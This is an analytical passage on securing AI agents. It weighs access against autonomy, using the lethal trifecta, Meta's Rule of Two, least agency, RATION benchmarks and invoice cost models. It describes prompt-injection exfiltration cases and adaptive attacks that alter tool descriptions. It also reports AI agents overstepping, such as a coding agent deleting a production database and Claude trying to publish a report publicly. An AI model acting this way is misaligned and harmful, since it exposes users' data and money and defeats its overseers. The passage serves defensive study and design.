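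The evidence for the ceiling argument comes from cases in which attackers misused an agent's live access. In EchoLeak and most of the eleven case studies, an attacker only had to supply text to misdirect an agent that was working normally for its user. These cases confirm that the danger is real in commercial products with several layers of protection. They are much weaker evidence that retrofits cannot make such products secure enough, because nearly every attack also needed an outbound route left open by mistake or a tool with too much freedom. Operator comes closest to showing a limit that retrofits cannot overcome, but even there a narrower list of permitted sites would have stopped the attack that the researchers describe.

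None of these cases involves the trade-off in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem. A user who asks about a GitHub issue has not asked anyone to copy her personal details to an unknown page, and a sufficiently careful reader could have seen that from the prompt alone. A case that fitted the theorem would look more like a well-forged invoice approval. Such a case might never appear in the literature on agents, because the company that paid would probably record it as invoice fraud.

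### What case reports leave out

Published cases are not a representative sample. Security companies and independent researchers, who look where a discovery will attract attention, found the flaws at Moltbook and in Copilot. Thefts of billions of dollars become public even if the victim wants to hide them, while a forwarded contract may go unnoticed. This can distort comparisons between kinds of attack. Suppose half of all token thefts become public, but only one in twenty attacks that misuse an agent's live access do, because those look like normal work. Ten published cases of each would then mean about 20 thefts and 200 misuses. Nobody knows the real proportions, so the larger losses in the published cases of stolen secrets do not show that stolen secrets are the larger problem.

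Victims also disclose things gradually. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, said that the incident might involve one engineer's laptop. The account that described two earlier break-ins and an AI tool came four days later, and it still lacks the detail to show which control on that tool was missing. Segal notes that even the victim may learn the facts late, because an employee who reports that a job interview may have infected his computer has to admit that he was looking for another job. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, but he advises companies to promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports a suspected infection of this kind.

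Case reports rarely mention failed attacks. Eleven successful attacks could come from eleven attempts or from 11,000, so the success rate could be 100% or 0.1%. Okta's account of the blocked token is a rare exception, and it is better evidence of which control works than the theft from any of the companies that accepted the token. Companies that run agents could publish similar details about the tool calls they block. Until they do, an owner can learn from a published case that an attack is possible, and often which control would have stopped it, but cannot use it to estimate *p*, the attack success rate, or *a*, the number of attacks to expect in a year.

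## Weighing what an agent can do against what it can reach

Owners may not have a good estimate of how often attackers will target their agent or how often they will succeed, but they can decide separately what the agent can reach and what it may do there without asking. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may get an agent into a system without establishing which actions it may take. For example, two mail assistants could hold the same payment token, with one allowed to pay bills overnight and the other required to ask before each payment.

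### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned users never to combine three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker who can get such an agent to read their text may be able to make the agent collect private data and send it out. The mailbox alone gives the mail assistant all three, because it contains private messages, accepts email from strangers and can send replies.

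The rule is mainly for people who connect tools themselves. Companies fixed most of the published attacks by closing the route the data left by, but they can't do this for tools that a user has combined. Willison does not accept filters as a substitute, because catching 95% of attacks is "very much a failing grade" in web security.

Removing any one of the three is enough, and Willison thinks outward communication is usually the easiest to give up. Without it, the mail assistant could still read and summarise everything and draft replies, but the user would have to send them herself.

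Closing every outward route is hard, as two 2026 examples in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* show. Anthropic had prevented Claude's web-reading tool from opening addresses that the model made up, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site where the links Claude chose would spell out information, and Claude disclosed a user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic has since closed the gap. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and opening one of those emails could load an outside image and pass data to an attacker.

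The trifecta rule covers only data theft, so an agent that follows it can still do other harm. An assistant that cannot send anything out could still delete the whole inbox, or put a fraudster's bank details in a summary that the user trusts.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers some of these harms. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. It recommends that an agent have at most two of them in a session until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it.

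Meta applies the rule to an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which is very like the mail assistant.

| Property removed | What the assistant can still do | What the user loses | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Read and answer mail from trusted senders, such as close friends | Help with mail from anyone new | A friend may forward a stranger's hostile text |
| Sensitive access | Work in a test environment | Help with her real mail | Very little |
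| Free action | Read everything, and write to trusted recipients or with approval | Unattended replies to new people | False summaries, and approvals she gives without reading |

An agent may also change its properties partway through a session. For instance, it could research something on the web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

The Rule of Two covers deletions and payments that a stranger's text triggers, because its third property includes changing things, but it does not cover an agent's own mistakes. In one of Meta's examples, the rule allows a coding agent to work on live company systems with little human intervention if it reads only trusted material. Such an agent could still delete a database by accident. Meta acknowledges this limitation and presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege.

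The rule excludes unattended work that needs all three properties, such as dealing with a whole inbox overnight. Meta concedes that some popular uses will not fit, because human approval would be disruptive or ineffective for a background process. The rule also ignores amounts. It treats a token that can spend $50 the same as one that can spend $50,000, because both give access to a sensitive system.

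### Least agency

In December 2025, OWASP published a list of the ten main security risks for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links many of the entries to real incidents and demonstrated attacks, including EchoLeak. The list introduces the principle of least agency, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for "safe, bounded tasks".

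Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026), which promotes the company's own products, explains how this differs from least privilege. A user with permission to delete team members can do it with one click, but an agent with the same permission should need a person's approval for each deletion. An older OWASP entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, separates three causes of trouble: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. The mail assistant would have the first if it came with a deletion tool that nobody needed, the second if its token covered every folder when one would do, and the third if it sent messages without asking.

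Under the principle of least agency, an agent has only the freedom its job requires, so the principle applies to mistakes as well as attacks. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent at the software company Replit that deleted a production database after inventing a maintenance task for itself.

But the principle is too vague to settle whether an assistant should pay invoices unattended, and two sensible owners could disagree. Even the minimum autonomy that some jobs require is also dangerous. HUMAN Security, a security vendor, interprets the principle as giving an agent no more autonomy than the business problem justifies, which would permit almost anything if the problem were important enough.

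### A thousand requests that look the same

These rules don't take into account how the harm from a wrong action compares with the harm from refusing a right one. When genuine and forged requests look identical, an agent must risk either carrying out a forged request or refusing a genuine one, as the theorem by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian shows, so its owner has to compare the harm each error would do.

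Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests that it cannot tell apart, of which 990 are genuine and 10 are forged. Acting on a forged request costs *L*, and blocking a genuine one costs *b*. Acting on all of them costs 10*L*, while blocking all of them costs 990*b*. Acting is therefore better only if

10*L* < 990*b*, or *L* < 99*b*.

If blocking an invoice causes $20 worth of trouble, blocking everything would cost $19,800, so the break-even loss is $1,980 per forgery. An assistant that can pay up to $4,800 per invoice could lose $48,000 to the ten forgeries, so it should block everything.

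A narrower credential lowers *L*. Suppose the payment token has a limit of $500, and 99 of the genuine invoices exceed it and go back to the user. The forgers can take at most $5,000, and the 99 returned invoices cost $1,980. The total is at most $6,980, far less than the cost of blocking everything or of paying everything under the old limit.

Verification changes the proportion of forgeries among the requests the assistant has to judge. Suppose the assistant can look up approvals in an accounting system, which confirms 900 of the genuine invoices and none of the forgeries. It can safely pay those 900. The other 100 include 10 forgeries, so forgeries are ten times as common among them as in the original batch, and the break-even loss falls to 9*b*, or $180. The assistant should block all 100, which costs $1,800 for the 90 genuine ones. Another kind of check might catch nine of the ten forgeries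 and stop no genuine invoices. The break-even loss would then rise to 990*b*, or $19,800, and the assistant could pay everything that passed.

| Arrangement | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Pay everything, up to $4,800 each | Up to $48,000 |
| Block everything | $19,800 |
| Pay up to $500 and return larger invoices to the user | Up to $6,980 |
| Pay after a check that catches nine forgeries | Up to $4,800 |
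| Pay only what the accounting system confirms | $1,800 |

The table leaves out the cost of running the checks and assumes that the number of forgeries stays the same. If early successes attracted 100 forgeries instead of 10, the break-even loss in the original batch would fall from $1,980 to $198.

The average loss is a poor guide when harm is rare but very large. Suppose one forgery in 10,000 empties an account holding $10 million and the others do no harm. The average loss is $1,000 per forgery, which is below the break-even figure, so acting appears worthwhile. In a batch with ten forgeries, the chance of losing the $10 million is about 0.1%. Out of 1,000 owners with one batch each, about one would lose $10 million, and the rest would lose nothing and might conclude that their agents were safe.

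Testing is unlikely to settle whether such a risk exists. To be 95% confident that fewer than one forgery in 10,000 causes a disaster, an owner would need to see about 30,000 forgeries without one. A more practical approach is to decide first on the largest loss the owner can bear, limit the credentials accordingly, and compare averages only among the arrangements that remain. If no limit is low enough, the NCSC's advice not to use a language model for the task applies.

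### RATION's limits on accumulated risk

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates of risk to decide what an agent can access while it works. It adapts an idea from a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. The idea is to put a number on the risk of each access, track the total, and compare it with a limit. All eleven authors are affiliated with Perplexity, which sells AI agents and would benefit if broad access proved manageable.

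Before a task begins, a language model reads the user's request and assigns it to a category, such as sorting email or making payments. Each category has a list of tools that past tasks of that kind used, and limits on the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or involve outsiders, and the number of tokens the agent uses. RATION normally sets each limit at the 95th percentile of past runs without attacks. For instance, if 95 of 100 email-sorting runs needed 12 tool calls or fewer, the limit is 12. The language model also extracts any constraints the user stated, such as a recipient or a maximum payment.

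Ordinary code then checks each tool call and blocks any that violates a stated constraint or uses an unlisted tool. If a call would exceed a numerical limit, the code holds it, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises that limit by half. An agent that keeps retrying can therefore continue, and after six interventions the limit is more than eleven times its original value. The numerical limits may interrupt a hijacked agent, but they do not cap the damage it can do.

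RATION preserved most of the agent's usefulness on AgentDyn, the benchmark of open-ended tasks on which several earlier defences failed. The agents in this comparison ran on GPT-4.1.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| RATION | 1.4% | 63.3% |
| DRIFT | 5.4% | 36.7% |
| Progent | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 0% |

RATION did less well on DTap, a newer benchmark covering 14 fields of work. With GPT-5.4, it reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. Utility under attack rose slightly, from 65.7% to 69.1%.

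Most of the protection came from the constraints the user stated, which alone reduced attack success on AgentDyn from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of usual tools reduced it to 5.9%, and adding the numerical limits reduced it to 1.4%. On the telecoms part of DTap, adding the numerical limits did not reduce attack success. These results are good evidence for enforcing what the user asked for, but weaker evidence for estimating risk from past behaviour.

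Du and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks on the telecoms tasks. One automated search raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to 12.0%, and another raised it to 15.7%. Every successful attack altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. When the researchers restored the genuine descriptions and ran new searches, both rates fell to 1.2%.

The limits may be more useful against agents that overstep on their own. An undefended agent did something unsafe in 10 of 12 tasks where a requested web page was missing, usually by probing parts of the site that the user had not mentioned. An agent with RATION did nothing unsafe in any of the 12, though that is a small sample.

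The system needs a representative history. In the main tests, the history came from other tasks in the same benchmark, which favours the system. When Du and colleagues used invented requests instead, attack success hardly changed, but the share of tasks the agents completed when not under attack fell from 63.3% to 53.3% on AgentDyn and from 80.0% to about 48% on another benchmark, ASB. A new owner with few records could see a similar drop, and real records might include attacks that nobody noticed.

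RATION's numbers are also only loosely related to harm. Archiving forty newsletters takes forty calls that change data, while sending a confidential contract to a stranger takes one. The researchers suggest adding measures for particular fields, such as finance, but an owner would still have to work out how much harm a leaked contract would do.

### What approval costs

The Rule of Two and least agency both rely on human approval when an agent needs more freedom, and Du and colleagues suggest it for RATION too. But approval takes time and does not always work. In the invoice example, suppose each approval costs *c*, and the user approves every genuine invoice and catches a share *s* of the forgeries. The total cost is

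1,000*c* + 10(1 − *s*)*L*.

If each approval costs $2 (*c*) and each missed forgery costs $4,800 (*L*), the total cost is $6,800 for a user who catches 90% of forgeries. It rises to about $43,500 if she catches only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. Approval is cheaper than blocking everything only if she catches at least 63%. She may well do better than the testers if she phones her business partner about each invoice, but then each approval costs more than $2.

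Frequent permission requests also make people less careful, as the testers' longer sessions showed. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. The old default was to ask about every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Many users responded by switching off some checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed.

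A sandbox can reduce the number of approval requests, because nobody needs to approve an action that can't affect anything outside the sandbox. The size of the reduction depends on which actions the sandbox can prove are safe. The Flowsh tests suggest that people could have far fewer decisions to make if the sandbox also tracked where data came from.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has a classifier make most of the decisions. Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the classifier may not explain the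 whole difference.

Whoever approves an action also needs information that the agent did not supply. Sotiropoulos describes a finance worker who approves a fraudulent payment because a false entry in an agent's memory caused it to report that the payment meets company policy. Auth0 recommends asking for consent on a separate screen with text that the agent did not write. This makes it harder for a hijacked agent to mislead the user, but the screen must show where the money is going, not just that the agent is requesting a payment.

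### Actions that can be undone

Approval is most valuable for irreversible actions. In its study of flagged sessions, Anthropic rated harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, which is easy to undo, scored 0. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

The mail assistant's actions also vary in how easily they can be undone. The user can move an archived message back to the inbox in seconds, and can recover a deleted one while it remains in the trash. A bank may be able to recall a payment. But if the assistant sends a contract to a stranger who reads it, nobody can undo the disclosure.

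Small differences between actions can matter a lot. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Both actions would have uploaded the same file, but only the internal upload would have been easy to undo.

Owners can make some actions more reversible by adding a delay. Suppose the payment service holds each payment for a day, and the user notices a share *u* of the forgeries in time to cancel them, at a cost of *R* each. The average loss from a forgery becomes

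(1 − *u*)*L* + *uR*.

If she notices 80% of forgeries and cancelling one costs $50, the average loss from a $4,800 forgery falls to $1,000. This is below the $1,980 break-even point, so the assistant could now pay without asking, but the worst loss from a single payment is still $4,800. The delay helps only if she sees the notice, so the bank should send it somewhere the assistant can't delete it.

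### The case for broad access

Restrictions make agents less useful even when nothing goes wrong. Willison, who warns about the trifecta more than almost anyone, said in 2025 that he got "enormous value" from running coding agents with as few restrictions as possible. Anthropic reports that its Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes for review. Keen users may have adopted it first, and more changes don't necessarily mean better software, but it is plausible that auto mode increases output. The robotics company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight and reviews the finished work in the morning. An agent that stopped for approval at 1 a.m. would sit idle until then.

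In the invoice example, *b* is large when broad access is valuable. If blocking a genuine request loses a customer worth $200, the break-even loss rises from $1,980 to $19,800. The tests of monitors and rebuilt agents also showed that strict controls can prevent most open-ended work, so the blocked requests may be the ones the user wanted an agent for.

Better models strengthen the case. In the test Anthropic commissioned, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against its latest models with permission checks bypassed and no additional safeguards, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if all three models faced the full set. But the testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the figure doesn't show how well the newer models would resist attacks designed for them. In the same test, attacks succeeded 19% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access, so an owner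 can't assume that every recent model is equally robust.

Giving an agent broad freedom is easiest to justify when its reach is small. Willison recommends that any cloud credentials a coding agent can see belong to accounts that serve no real customers and have strict spending limits. The agent can then do almost anything in those accounts, and anyone who steals the credentials can't spend much.

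### Three versions of the mail assistant

The same trade-offs apply to the mail assistant. In this table, the version with per-task access gets its permissions from the user's request before it reads any mail, and the user approves each payment.

| | Read-only | Per-task access, with approval for payments | Full standing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks possible | Searches, summaries and suggested replies | Also sending replies, changing the calendar and paying bills, if the request makes clear what is needed | Everything, including dealing with new mail overnight |
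| Worst loss | She acts on a false summary, or private mail leaks through an outward route that someone overlooked | A hijacked task misuses whatever it can reach, or she approves a fraudulent payment | An attacker gets the mail, the private code and as much money as the payment service will release |
| User effort | High, because she carries out every action | Moderate, because she has to make precise requests and check payments | Very low until something goes wrong |

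To see how much time each step up in access saves, suppose she has 100 jobs a month. Sixty only involve reading, 30 require a reply or a calendar change, and 10 are payments. With the read-only assistant, she does the other 40 herself at five minutes each, or 200 minutes in total. With per-task access, she spends two minutes checking each payment and one minute on each of ten requests for extra permission, or 30 minutes in total. Full standing access saves those 30 minutes as well.

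Moving from read-only to per-task access therefore saves her 170 minutes a month. Moving on to standing access saves 30 more but exposes every account during every task, and few people would accept that exposure for half an hour a month. Per-task access would work less well for someone who mostly wants the assistant to deal with whatever arrives. It would either interrupt them constantly, which would save less time than the example suggests, or grant nearly everything at the start, which would give less protection.

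She can also choose a different version for each account. Standing access to a calendar with little private information may be worth the risk, while for payments she could require approval and set a low limit. Her mailbox is the hardest case, because no spending cap applies to it and she cannot take back what the assistant sends. If she lets the assistant reply to strangers unattended, giving it a separate address and only the messages it needs would be safer.
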